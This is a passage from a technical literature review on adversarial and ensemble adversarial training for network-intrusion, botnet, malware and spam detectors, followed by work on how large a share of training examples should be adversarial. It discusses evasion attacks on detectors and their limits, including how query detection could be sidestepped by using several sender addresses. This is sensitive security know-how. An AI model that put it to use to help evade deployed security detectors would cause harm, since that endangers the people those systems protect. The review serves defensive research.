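Training on examples from plain PGD protected botnet detectors as well as training on examples from FENCE, a gradient attack that updates related fields together. None of the PGD examples obeyed the rules of the data, but PGD moved the rows in nearly the same direction as FENCE, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.97. On Neris, both attacks made their largest change to the same field, the number of bytes sent from port 443.

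The perfect scores may overstate the networks' robustness, however, because FENCE depends on gradients. On similar botnet data, the gradient attack CAPGD found no adversarial examples, but the full CAA, which adds a search attack, reduced one network's robust accuracy to zero. A search attack might therefore still defeat the networks that withstood FENCE. The Rbot result also has little practical value, because that detector's AUC on clean data was only 63.5%, where 50% is chance.

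For malware, unrealistic examples had almost no effect. The detector was a random forest, so Dyrmishi and colleagues computed the PGD examples on a separate neural network, much as ensemble adversarial training uses a static source model. They also tried MoEvA2, a version of the search attack in CAA. All of its examples satisfied the written rules, yet robust accuracy fell slightly, to 75.8%. Increasing the number of unrealistic examples from 1,500 to 6,000 also made no difference.

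AIMED changed the programs in ways that the other attacks did not. Its perturbations had an average cosine similarity of only 0.39 to theirs and were far larger. The successful defence trained on examples from AIMED, so the 95.2% does not measure how well it would resist a different tool for editing programs.

The malware result also casts doubt on a finding in *TabularBench*, whose malware data come from this study. Even without any defence, all five of its networks kept a robust accuracy of at least 92% under CAA, and the paper calls them completely robust. But AIMED fooled a random forest on almost a quarter of the malware. The results don't directly contradict each other because the models differ, but CAA may be too weak for a table with 24,222 fields.

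In these experiments, how useful an example was for training depended more on whether it changed the same fields in the same direction as the real attack than on whether it obeyed the written rules. Obeying the rules is neither sufficient nor always necessary. A defender needs at least some realistic examples to check that the changes match.

### Attackers of deployed detectors

Researchers devised all of these attacks. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use simpler methods. They found no case of an attacker using gradients or adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures.

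Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a phishing detector in commercial use. In July 2022 alone, there were some 9,000 phishing pages that it could not classify confidently and that experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small sample of the rest and found tricks known for decades. This is good evidence that simple evasion works, but the sample excludes any page that the detector confidently accepted, however its maker designed it.

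Real detectors also contain more than one classifier. Facebook's spam detector has four layers that combine learned models with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Only a few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system delays its response, so an attacker may not learn which change helped.

In a 2021 competition to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so query counts were a poor measure of how long each attack took. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, as saying that the expensive part of such an attack is building a tool that produces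 varied attacks without an obvious common mark, not the optimisation.

Later work on network intrusion largely accepts this view. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites it to support its own argument, and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers changes made without any knowledge of the model the more practical threat. The 2026 paper argues that real attackers cannot see a deployed model's gradients or easily query it, and that the rules between fields make gradient attacks harder still. The lack of access would not stop a transfer attack, but the rules between fields are a more serious obstacle.

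An attacker can also search systematically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best.

Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot prove attackers never compute gradients, and their case studies date from 2021 and 2022. They also see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Ensemble adversarial training is one such defence. But most of the evasive phishing pages they studied were new to the detector rather than slightly altered versions of known pages, so training on small perturbations may do little to help detect them.

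## Security experiments with several source models

Researchers have applied ensemble adversarial training to security data mainly in network-intrusion detection. Many intrusion-detection studies that use this name or a similar one instead train on examples from several attack algorithms or combine several classifiers at prediction time. Two sets of experiments do train detectors on adversarial examples made on other models, so they provide the most direct evidence on whether the gains seen with images carry over to tabular data.

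### Three detectors as sources for one another

Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras (2020) introduced attacks on intrusion detectors and defences against them in *Tiki-Taka*, and gave a fuller account in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*. Their main data set, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, has 16.8 million network flows, of which 16.3% are malicious, spanning 14 kinds of attack. They trained three neural networks on 65 fields per flow: a fully connected network, a convolutional one, and a C-LSTM, which adds a memory for sequences to a convolutional network. One version of each network labels a flow benign or malicious, and another also names the kind of attack. The two-class versions caught about 95% of malicious flows and had an overall accuracy of 98.7%.

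They ran FGSM, its multi-step version and the momentum attack on all the networks, using 250,000 malicious flows. They added the 3.45 million successful adversarial examples to the original training data and retrained each network. Each network learned from examples made on its own earlier version and on two other designs, but no new examples were made on it during retraining. This is ensemble adversarial training with only static source models. The researchers also used three attack algorithms and let the retrained networks vote, so the experiment combines all three procedures called ensemble adversarial training.

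The networks were not trained on the test attacks. Five algorithms each tried to disguise 50,000 malicious flows by querying the detector, which returned only whether a flow passed as benign. The Pointwise attack, for example, adds noise until a flow passes, then restores the original fields one at a time for as long as the flow still passes. NES estimates the gradient from many queries and uses it for PGD.

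The attacker could change 22 fields, mostly timings, by up to 20% each. An altered row also had to pass some consistency checks. For instance, the mean gap between packets, plus or minus one standard deviation, had to lie between the shortest and longest gap. But the checks did not compare the altered fields with fixed ones such as packets per second, so some rows that passed may still describe impossible flows. The rules for the training examples were looser, allowing any field to change within the same 20%.

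The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the five algorithms. In the voting ensemble, a flow passes only if all three networks classify it as benign.

| Detector | Two classes, no retraining | Two classes, retrained | Two classes, retrained with query detection | 15 classes, no retraining | 15 classes, retrained | 15 classes, retrained with query detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
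| Fully connected | 33.8 | 22.9 | 4.8 | 25.2 | 15.2 | 5.4 |
| Convolutional | 19.8 | 13.8 | 4.7 | 28.2 | 16.5 | 5.0 |
| C-LSTM | 27.2 | 19.9 | 4.7 | 14.0 | 11.7 | 4.7 |
| Voting ensemble | 11.0 | 12.0 | 4.6 | 13.4 | 10.6 | 4.6 |

Retraining lowered the success rate against single networks by 17% to 41%. The average reduction was 5.78 percentage points for two classes and 6.70 for 15, leaving average rates of 17.1% and 13.5%. The paper's text reports 5.78% and 6.70% as the rates after retraining, but its charts show that they are the reductions.

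With two classes, the original networks voting together did better than any single retrained network. By contrast, one perturbation usually fooled the whole MNIST ensemble of Goodfellow and colleagues. The three networks here differ in design, and under the unanimity rule an attacker has to fool all of them with the same small changes. Retraining the ensemble's members brought no further benefit with two classes and only a modest one with 15.

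NES became much more effective after the two-class C-LSTM was retrained, with its success rate rising from 6.3% to 18.8% of flows. The original network was not especially robust, since the other four attacks had succeeded against it on 24–36% of flows. NES may have done poorly at first because the network's gradient was hard to estimate. If retraining made the gradient more informative, the result resembles the one on ImageNet, where ensemble adversarial training removed some of the gradient masking and white-box Step-LL then worked better.

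### How much of the gain comes from the source models

All these attacks query the retrained detector directly, whereas Tramèr and colleagues designed the method to defend against transferred examples. The closest experiment to a transfer test used the examples that had fooled the original networks. Of those made on the two-class versions, 40% still fooled the fully connected network after retraining, 53% the convolutional one and 48% the C-LSTM. The attack algorithms were again new, but each original network had already been used as a static source model.

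These figures look less impressive beside the transfer rates between the original networks. Without adversarial training, only 22% of the examples made on the fully connected network fooled the convolutional one, and 29% fooled the C-LSTM, while 70% of the examples made on the convolutional network fooled the fully connected one. Replacing a detector with one of a different design could therefore stop as many old examples as retraining it adversarially. Even retraining on clean data might stop some of them, since it changes the weights.

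Zhang and colleagues did not compare their method with such a clean retraining or with adversarial training on examples from a single source model. The experiment therefore shows that adding the examples helped, but not how much of the benefit came from using three source models.

The loss in performance on clean data was small but not negligible. Recall stayed at 95–96%, but precision fell for every detector except the fully connected network. The published figures imply that the C-LSTM's false alarms rose from about 0.6% to 0.9% of benign flows, and that the voting ensemble's rose from about 0.7% to 1.1%, or some 4,000 more per million.

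Retraining also helped the 15-class networks recognise some rare, unaltered attacks. The fully connected network labelled 58% of SQL injections (malicious database commands) as benign before retraining and 4% afterwards, though it still often mistook them for another kind of web attack. The sample is tiny, with only 87 SQL injection flows in the whole data set.

### Detecting the queries

Query detection worked better than retraining. The system stores up to 500 recent flows from each sender's address. A neural network reduces each flow to three numbers and is trained to place it close to slightly altered copies of itself and far from unrelated flows. If a new flow lies very close to its 200 nearest neighbours in the store, the system treats the sender as an attacker trying out variations and can block the address. Four of the attacks triggered the alarm at their 201st query, the earliest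 possible, and the fifth did so by its 208th.

Most of the attacks that still succeeded needed only one query, so the detector had already missed the unaltered flow. These were largely infiltration flows, in which an intruder tries to spread from a machine inside the network. Infiltration flows made up 10.4% of the attacked flows, and the original two-class networks had missed about 56% of them. Those missed flows were 5.8% of all attacked flows, almost exactly the success rate that remained for four of the five attacks.

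The researchers had made infiltration traffic harder to detect by removing three fields, including the total time between packets sent in the reverse direction. A change in timing would affect these fields, so they were removed to keep the altered rows consistent. When the researchers restored the total-time field, the detection rate for infiltration rose above 97%. Removing fields can therefore make a test more realistic in one respect but weaken the detector on ordinary traffic.

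The alarm also depends on the attacker using one address. Pointwise needed about 360 queries on average per successful flow against the original two-class networks, so an attacker with two or three addresses could often stay below 200 on each. The store holds more than 200 flows to allow for an attacker who mixes queries with unrelated traffic, but the researchers did not test one who spreads queries over several addresses.

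They repeated the study on CICIDS2017, an older dataset from the same source. With all the defences in place, attacks succeeded only on infiltration, where four of the five algorithms succeeded on a third of the flows. Performance on clean data improved slightly after retraining. But this test combined retraining with query detection, so it doesn't isolate the effect of ensemble adversarial training.

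### Examples made on one network or on an ensemble

Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) directly compared a single source model with several in *CARE*, a test platform for security classifiers. They tested 12 kinds of detector, including neural networks, decision trees and voting ensembles, on five data sets covering intrusions, malware and spam. Unlike many papers in the field, theirs separates training on examples from other models ("transfer ensemble adversarial training") from training on several attack algorithms ("multi-attack adversarial training").

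In the transfer experiment, the attacker computes adversarial examples on a combination of substitute models and adjusts the weight of each model to fool the target more often. This attack succeeded against undefended detectors more than half the time on average. The attack was less reliable when the substitutes had equal weights. On CICIDS2017, the equal-weight version succeeded about 60% of the time against XGBoost and two of the ensembles, but less than 10% of the time against a fully connected network and an ensemble of neural networks.

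The researchers then trained detectors on examples made on one of four substitutes: a fully connected network, XGBoost, an ensemble of neural networks, or an ensemble that mixes neural networks and trees. They tested eight detectors and measured the defence success rate, the share of attacked examples that fail to fool the detector. Training on examples from the single neural network gave a rate of about 80%, and training on those from the ensemble of networks gave more than 95%, both approximate values from a chart. The average across the four substitutes was about 90%.

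This large difference is some evidence that several source models help on security data. However, *CARE* uses its ensemble differently from Tramèr and colleagues, who chose one source model at random for each batch, so every example came from one model. In *CARE*, each perturbation has to fool the combined output of several networks, which may make it stronger or less dependent on any one network's peculiarities. The result could therefore come from better examples rather than more varied ones.

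It is also unclear how unfamiliar the test attacks were. The attacker combines substitute models, and the paper's earlier transfer attacks use a fully connected network and XGBoost, which are also among the defender's substitutes. No model in the paper is used only for testing. If the attacker's combination resembles the ensemble used in training, the comparison favours that ensemble, as in the deepfake experiment of Serrano and colleagues.

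Zhang, Liu and Dong conclude that this kind of training is already sufficient against transfer attacks and turn to attackers who combine several algorithms. That conclusion is too strong, because their test had no held-out model. A defence success rate, like robust accuracy in *TabularBench*, also ignores false alarms. They report that ordinary adversarial training on a single attack hardly changed detection of unaltered malicious rows, but false alarms could still have increased.

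### Training on several attack algorithms

The main result of *CARE* concerns multi-attack adversarial training, although the paper calls its new method "robust ensemble adversarial training". A detector trained on one attack may fail against another. *CARE* cites Al-Dujaili and colleagues, who showed this for malware detectors in 2018. A defender can therefore train on examples from several attacks and weight their losses, much as PubDef weights its pairs of source model and attack.

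Average training gives all attacks the same weight. For each row, worst-case training uses only the example from the attack with the highest loss. The new method searches for one set of weights that protects against all attacks together.

To compare sets of weights, the researchers count a row as defended only if the detector withstands every attack on it. Suppose one attack fools a detector on rows 1–10 out of 100 and another fools it on rows 6–20. The detector withstands the first attack on 90 rows and the second on 85, but both on only 80. Testing a set of weights means retraining the detector, so the researchers use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose a promising set to try next.

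The experiments used the same six attacks for training and testing. FGSM, C&W and JSMA use gradients, while ZOSGD, the Boundary attack and HopSkipJump query the detector. The experiments also included an adaptive attacker who adjusts the mixture of attacks to the detector. The table gives the defence success rate against this attacker in per cent, followed by the single attack that did the most harm.

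| Data set | Average training | Worst-case training | Optimised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017, intrusions | 4.91, JSMA | 3.88, JSMA | 98.19, JSMA |
| TwitterSpam, spam links | 38.7, JSMA | 45.25, Boundary | 82.34, JSMA |
| Bodmas, Windows malware | 14.71, FGSM | 0.6, Boundary | 90.99, FGSM |
| CICAndMal2017, malware traffic | 48.7, JSMA | 55.25, Boundary | 83.34, JSMA |

In all twelve cases, the result against the adaptive attacker is the same as the result against the most harmful single attack. On CICIDS2017, for instance, average training kept 4.91% against both JSMA and the adaptive mixture. Mixing the six attacks therefore gave the attacker no advantage over using the most harmful one alone. Since all six also supplied training examples, the experiment measures robustness to the worst attack seen in training, and the 98.19% does not measure robustness to an attack that the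 defender left out.

As with the worst-attack figures on ImageNet, an attacker who chose the best attack separately for each row could do better. The researchers' criterion for choosing the weights describes this attacker. The comparison also favours the new method, because the search chose its weights for resistance to these same six attacks. Even so, the optimised weights protect less well than worst-case training against some of them. On TwitterSpam, they kept 90.74% against HopSkipJump, compared with 98.43% for worst-case training.

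JSMA behaves so differently partly because it has a different budget. It changes the few fields that most affect the output, and the researchers limited the sum of its changes to 1. FGSM could change every field, but each by at most 0.05. If the fields run from 0 to 1, JSMA can move one field across its whole range. On CICIDS2017, FGSM fooled an undefended logistic regression on 6.2% of rows, and JSMA fooled it on 98.4%.

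This does not explain why the two simpler methods failed so completely, since they also trained on JSMA examples. Worst-case training in particular should have kept choosing JSMA examples as long as they had the highest loss. The baselines may have needed longer training or a better balance of adversarial and clean rows, but the paper does not investigate the cause.

The table contains fewer independent results than it appears to. All 21 published figures for CICAndMal2017, including those for single attacks, differ from the corresponding TwitterSpam figures by a whole number of points. In ten cases the difference is exactly 10 points, as with 38.7 and 48.7. The data sets are unrelated, and the paper does not explain the pattern, so the CICAndMal2017 results should carry little weight until someone reproduces them.

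The test samples also seem to have been small. The CICIDS2017 percentages all correspond to whole-number counts out of 387, and the Bodmas percentages to whole-number counts out of 333. Samples of this size are large enough to distinguish 4.91% from 98.19%, but too small to support conclusions from differences of one or two percentage points.

Li and Li had already applied worst-case training to Android malware in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (2020). According to *CARE*, they let the attacker use several algorithms and several sets of permitted changes. They also combined networks into a voting ensemble, so their defence uses two of the procedures called ensemble adversarial training. The poor results for worst-case training in *CARE* concern only the training strategy, so they do not show that Li and Li's complete defence would fail.

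### Attack algorithms left out of training

Haroon and Ali (2023), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training Based Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, separated familiar attacks from unfamiliar ones. In their ensemble, a decision tree, a random forest, a nearest-neighbour classifier and logistic regression make a joint prediction. They left out two other types of classifier because these gave erratic results under attack. They trained the ensemble on adversarial examples and tested it on three intrusion data sets, NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017. They report that the adversarially trained ensemble gave better results.

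All the adversarial examples came from one fully connected network, which was not part of the group. Every test is therefore a transfer attack from a neural network to classifiers of other kinds, and no test covers an attacker with a different source model. Haroon and Ali call the familiar attacks white-box and the unfamiliar ones black-box, although neither uses the weights of the defended classifiers.

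The difficulty of such a test depends on which algorithm the defender leaves out of training. Haroon and Ali used FGSM, PGD, the momentum attack and JSMA. The first three all follow the sign of the gradient, so a detector trained on two of them has already been trained on examples similar to those the third produces. JSMA is a harder test because it changes only selected fields.

Another 2019 study that Haroon and Ali summarise trained classifiers on three of four attacks (FGSM, JSMA, DeepFool and C&W) and tested them on the fourth. It used records of denial-of-service attacks, which try to overload a service. Before adversarial training, the attacks lowered AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks malicious rows above benign ones, by 13% on NSL-KDD and 40% on CICIDS2017. Afterwards, the unfamiliar attack still lowered performance by 4% and 18%. Training on other algorithms removed more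 than half of the damage, although a random forest lost only 0.1% of its AUC. The study varied the algorithms and not the source models, so it is evidence for multi-attack adversarial training.

*Def-IDS*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, takes another approach to unfamiliar attacks. It combines adversarial training on several attacks with synthetic rows generated without an attack algorithm. The paper calls the adversarial training "multi-source", but the sources are four attack algorithms: FGSM, its multi-step version, DeepFool and JSMA. "Ensemble" refers to combining the two kinds of training data, which are used to train a single neural network to identify different kinds of intrusion in CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

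The synthetic rows come from a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks with opposing goals:

$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The generator G turns random numbers z into artificial rows, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that a row is real. As D gets better at recognising artificial rows, G has to make them more realistic. Wang and colleagues expect many of these rows to lie near the boundaries between classes, where the original data leave gaps that attackers can exploit. They extended the usual design so that one generator covers all kinds of intrusion, rather than training a separate one for each.

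*TabularBench* gives the idea some support, since synthetic rows alone sometimes made phishing detectors more robust than adversarial training did. But a generator learns to imitate real traffic, and an attack may produce rows unlike any real traffic. More rows near the boundary may not help against such attacks.

Wang and colleagues report better precision, recall, F1 score and accuracy than with three other defences. Haroon and Ali report that *Def-IDS* was more than 90% effective against all four attacks. Because the same four algorithms supplied training examples, this figure does not measure robustness to an unknown attack. Measuring that would require testing the synthetic rows alone or leaving an algorithm out of training. However, Wang and colleagues say that robustness to one attack partly carries over to others.

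A 2022 study of CICIDS2017, also summarised by Haroon and Ali, again combined adversarial training with a group of classifiers. It tested five types of classifier against six attacks, which lowered performance by an average of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. Logistic regression was the most robust, though its average F1 score under attack was 0.52. Examples made on a neural network transferred best. If that holds more widely, a neural network is a sensible static source model even when the defender's detector is a decision tree. However, the study's defence was for a group of classifiers and did not address the choice of source models.

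### How the main tests compare

The experiments by Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras and those in *CARE* are the most detailed, and the table below compares their test conditions. Both restrict which fields an attacker can change, and *CARE* also recalculates fields that depend on others. Neither confirms that a real flow, program or message could produce the altered rows used in these tests. Zhang, Liu and Dong attack working Windows programs elsewhere in their paper, and their best attack lowered a malware detector's detection rate from 84.5% to 29.5%. However, they did not test either kind of ensemble training against those attacks.

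Both papers also report only one result per setting, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs. This matters most for small differences, such as the one-point rise in the attack success rate when the two-class voting ensemble was retrained.

| Experiment | Held-out source model | Held-out attack algorithm | Feasible examples | Adaptive attacker | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
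| Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras, old examples | No | Yes | Partly | No | None reported |
| Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras, new attacks by query | Not a transfer test | Yes | Partly | Only through queries | None reported |
| *CARE*, transfer attacks | None reported | None reported | Partly | Adjusts the mix of source models | None reported |
| *CARE*, several attack algorithms | Not a transfer test | No | Partly | Adjusts the mix of familiar attacks | None reported |

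## Experiments on the share of adversarial examples

Few of the experiments described so far varied how many adversarial examples the network trained on. Tramèr and colleagues used them for half of the training data, and Serrano and colleagues for a fifth. The number matters because too many adversarial examples may lower accuracy on clean data, and because realistic ones take a long time to make.

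### Four quantities behind one word

"The share of adversarial examples" can refer to four quantities:

- the adversarial share of each batch;
- the weight of the adversarial examples in the loss;
- the fraction of the data set that the defender perturbs at some point in training;
- the split of the adversarial examples between the network being trained and static source models.

The loss function of Kurakin and colleagues has separate settings for the batch share and the weight:

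$$\text{Loss} = \frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\left(\sum_{i \in \text{clean}} L(h(x_i), y_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \in \text{adv}} L(h(x_i^{\text{adv}}), y_i)\right)$$

Here m is the number of images in the batch, k is the number of adversarial ones, and λ is the weight of each adversarial image relative to a clean one. Kurakin and colleagues used m = 32, k = 16 and λ = 0.3. The 16 clean images have a total weight of 16 and the 16 adversarial ones have 16 × 0.3 = 4.8, so the adversarial images make up half of the batch but only 4.8/20.8, or 23%, of the weight in the loss.

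Adversarial examples can still contribute more to the loss than clean ones, because the network usually does worse on them. If the average loss is 0.5 on a clean image and 2.0 on an adversarial one, the clean images contribute 8 and the adversarial ones 9.6, or 55% of the total.

Seven adversarial images at full weight, with 25 clean ones, would make up almost the same share of the total weight (22%) as 16 adversarial images at a low weight. They would need less than half the attack computation, which depends on k and not on λ. But using 16 gives the network more adversarial examples in each step.

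Some papers use one number for both the loss weight and the share of adversarial examples. In *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained a network to reject adversarial inputs by assigning them to an extra class. Their formula uses α as the weight of the clean loss, while their training procedure uses it as the probability that the network trains on the clean version of an image in a given epoch instead of the adversarial one. The two uses have the same effect on average. The researchers fixed α at 0.5 and did not test other values.

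Defenders who report an adversarial share of 25% could have perturbed almost all of the data set or only a quarter of it, depending on how they chose the images. If they perturb a random 25% of each batch, an image has a 75% chance of staying clean in any one epoch but only a 0.3% chance of staying clean in all of 20 epochs. If they perturb the same 25% of the data set every time, the other 75% stays clean throughout training.

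In ensemble adversarial training, the split can change while the other three quantities stay fixed, as it did when Tramèr and colleagues added a third static source model.

### Why a small share can be enough

An invented example shows how the share affects the result. Suppose training has to choose between two classifiers. Classifier A gets 2% of clean inputs and 60% of attacked inputs wrong, while B gets 4% and 20% wrong. If a fraction p of the training examples is adversarial, the error rates on the whole mixture are

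$$A: \; 0.02(1-p) + 0.60p \qquad\qquad B: \; 0.04(1-p) + 0.20p$$

B has the lower error rate when 0.40p > 0.02(1 − p), which means p is above 0.02/0.42, or about 4.8%. A third classifier, C, gets 10% of clean inputs and 15% of attacked inputs wrong. The table shows each classifier's error rate on the training mixture, in per cent.

| Adversarial share | A | B | C | Training prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
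| 0% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | A |
| 3% | 3.7 | 4.5 | 10.2 | A |
| 10% | 7.8 | 5.6 | 10.5 | B |
| 50% | 31.0 | 12.0 | 12.5 | B |
| 90% | 54.2 | 18.4 | 14.5 | C |

C overtakes B only at 54.5%. Raising the share from 3% to 10% therefore changes the outcome, but raising it further to 50% does not. In general, if a more robust classifier makes c more errors on clean inputs and b fewer on attacked ones, training selects it once the share is above c/(c + b). This threshold is low when a small loss of clean accuracy brings a large gain in robustness.

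The weight in the loss, λ, works in the same way. If half of each batch is adversarial, B has a lower training loss than A once λ is above 0.05, so the 0.3 that Kurakin and colleagues used would be more than enough in this example.

The share also acts as an assumption about how often attacks happen. If attackers alter only 1% of the inputs the classifier receives in use, A makes fewer mistakes overall (2.6% against 4.2%), but training with a share of 50% still selects B. That may be the right choice for a security system, where a missed attack can do far more harm than a false alarm.

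Real training changes the weights gradually and minimises a smooth loss, so robustness need not appear suddenly at one threshold. The attacks also change as the network changes. The example above also leaves out the number of adversarial examples. A share of 5% means 50,000 adversarial examples in a data set of a million rows but only 50 in a data set of 1,000, which may be too few for the network to learn anything general.

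### Keeping some of the training data clean

The min-max method of Mądry and colleagues trains only on adversarial examples. Several other researchers got better results by keeping some clean images. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reports that an equal mixture of clean and multi-step adversarial losses performed better than the min-max objective alone.

Kurakin and colleagues found that mixing clean and adversarial images in each batch worked better on ImageNet than using only adversarial examples, as earlier work had done on MNIST and CIFAR10. With the mixture, clean accuracy fell only from 78.4% to 77.6%. They noted that adversarial training did not lower clean accuracy on the two smaller data sets, so there was less reason to keep clean images in those batches. Training against stronger attacks does lower clean accuracy on CIFAR10, as the PGD-trained network in *A Direct Approach to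 Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* showed.

Hosseini and colleagues saw the same problem when training an attacker's substitute network. They trained it first on clean images and then on adversarial examples alone. The network began to do poorly on clean images, so they alternated between clean images and adversarial examples. Their substitutes had only 100 handwritten digits or 150 traffic signs to learn from, which probably made the problem worse.

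A defender can also start with clean images and add adversarial ones later. Kurakin and colleagues delayed adversarial training by up to 40,000 of about 150,000 updates. The longest delay reduces the adversarial share over the whole run from 50% to about 37%. Clean accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points, but longer delays lowered accuracy under large perturbations by up to 4%. A delay changes the timing of the adversarial examples as well as their number, so this does not show that a constant share of 37% would reduce robustness as much.

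Kurakin and colleagues also found that training with a single ε made the network robust only to perturbations of that size. They therefore drew a different ε between 0 and 16 for each image, with small values more likely than large ones. The average works out to about 5.8, so most of the adversarial images in their batches were much weaker than the maximum.

### Perturbing only the vulnerable images

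If perturbing some images improves robustness more than perturbing others, a defender could save time by perturbing only those. In *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?*, Gupta and Narayan (2023) look for images on which the network is easy to fool. Every four epochs, they alter each training image in two ways that need little computation, shifting every pixel at random by up to 60 levels or drawing a few one-pixel-wide lines across the image. They repeat this three times and count the image as vulnerable if the network's prediction changes.

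About 30–40% of the training images are vulnerable by this test. The network trains on adversarial versions of these images in every third step and on clean images in the other two. The vulnerable group changes during training, so more than 40% of the data set may be adversarial at some point.

Gupta and Narayan tried this with FGSM training and with free adversarial training, which saves time by reusing the gradients from the weight updates to compute perturbations. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, averaged over four runs. The ImageNet figures are top-5 accuracies.

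| Data set and method | All images perturbed | Vulnerable images only | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 97.7 | 98.7 | 37.9 → 10.8 min |
| CIFAR10, FGSM | 86.1 | 85.5 | 49.7 → 25.1 h |
| ImageNet, free adversarial training | 83.5 | 81.8 | 64.1 → 53.5 h |

Perturbing fewer images saved time and barely changed the measured robustness. On CIFAR10, Gupta and Narayan also varied the ratio of clean to adversarial steps and judged two to one the best compromise. More clean steps saved more time but slightly lowered robust accuracy.

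The paper does not clearly name the test attack. If it was FGSM, gradient masking could explain why the accuracies on MNIST and CIFAR10 are so high, and the two versions might differ more under PGD. The paper gives clean accuracy only for networks without adversarial training, so it does not show whether perturbing fewer images protects clean accuracy. It also has no comparison with randomly chosen images, which would show whether the selection matters.

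Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, include that comparison. They perturb 25% of each batch with ten-step PGD and usually choose images close to the decision boundary. For each image, they compute the margin:

$$\text{margin}(x) = f(x)_y - \max_{j \neq y} f(x)_j$$

An image's margin is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The chance of selecting an image is inversely proportional to the absolute value of its margin, so an image with a margin of 0.1 is 20 times as likely to be chosen as one with a margin of 2. An image that the network gets badly wrong has a large negative margin, so it is also rarely chosen. A second version gives preference to images whose gradients point in nearly the same direction as the average gradient of the batch.

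The table gives accuracy in per cent on clean images and under PGD with 40 steps.

| Images perturbed in each batch | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR10, clean | CIFAR10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0 | 0.0 | 89.3 | 11.6 |
| 25%, at random | 97.4 | 89.0 | 71.3 | 30.2 |
| 25%, by gradient | 98.3 | 90.8 | 73.5 | 32.2 |
| 25%, by margin | 98.1 | 91.3 | 79.3 | 40.3 |
| 100% | 97.8 | 91.1 | 78.7 | 38.0 |

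On MNIST, perturbing a random quarter of the images gave nearly all of the robustness, as the threshold argument suggests. On CIFAR10, it gave about 70% of the improvement, and only choosing images by margin matched full adversarial training. The number of images a defender needs to perturb may therefore depend on which ones they pick and how hard the task is.

The results of Ye and colleagues are better evidence that a defender can perturb fewer images than that he can give adversarial examples less weight, because the experiment may not have reduced that weight. The loss is the average over the perturbed images plus λ times the average over all the clean images in the batch. With λ = 1, the adversarial part has half of the weight whether the defender perturbs 25% of the batch or 100%. If he perturbs 32 images in a batch of 128, each one then counts four times as much as a clean image. The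 paper does not report the value of λ. In Kurakin and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, adversarial examples made up half of the batch but had less than a quarter of the weight.

The CIFAR10 figures also need some caution. The network without adversarial training reached only 89.3% clean accuracy, while Zimmer and Karame's network of the same design reached 95%, so the training may have been short. The undefended network also kept 11.6% accuracy under PGD, while those in other experiments were close to zero, which may mean that the test attack was weak. Contrary to what one would expect, perturbing a random quarter of the images lowered clean accuracy more than perturbing all of them. Ye and colleagues also planned to test with AutoAttack, but their tables contain only the PGD results, with one figure per setting. The advantage of margin selection over full PGD training, 2.2 points on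 CIFAR10, could easily disappear in a stronger test.

Training time also fell by less than the nearly twofold reduction the paper claims. Perturbing a quarter of the images removes about three quarters of the attack computation, but it cut training time on CIFAR10 by only 22%, from 256 minutes to 199.

A defender can also fix the subset of examples to perturb before adversarial training begins, as Losch, Omran and colleagues did in *On adversarial training without perturbing all examples* (2024). According to Ye and colleagues, that method chose images by predictive entropy, which measures how uncertain a network's prediction is. With two classes, probabilities of 50% and 50% have an entropy of 1 bit, and probabilities of 99% and 1% have an entropy of 0.08 bits. The resulting network was about as robust as one trained on adversarial versions of the whole data set. Ye and colleagues object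 that the method needs an ordinary network trained beforehand, and that this network's uncertainty estimates may be wrong.

### When there are too few data

All of these experiments had tens of thousands of training images or more. With very few, adversarial training can lower robust accuracy, as Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) show in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*. They divide robust error into two parts:

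$$\text{robust error} \;\le\; \text{clean error} + \text{susceptibility}$$

Susceptibility is the share of inputs for which an attack changes the classifier's prediction, whether or not the original prediction was correct. Adversarial training lowers susceptibility but can raise clean error, the error rate on unmodified inputs. If clean error rises by more than susceptibility falls, the classifier is less robust than one trained normally.

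Clarysse and colleagues prove that this happens in a simple linear setting. One feature identifies the class perfectly, with a value of r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other. The other d − 1 features are random noise, and there are more of them than the n training examples. The attacker can change only the informative feature, by up to ε_te. Adversarial training does the same to the training examples, by up to ε_tr. The robust error of the trained classifier is then

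$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r/2 - \varepsilon_{\text{tr}}}{\tilde{\varphi}}\right)$$

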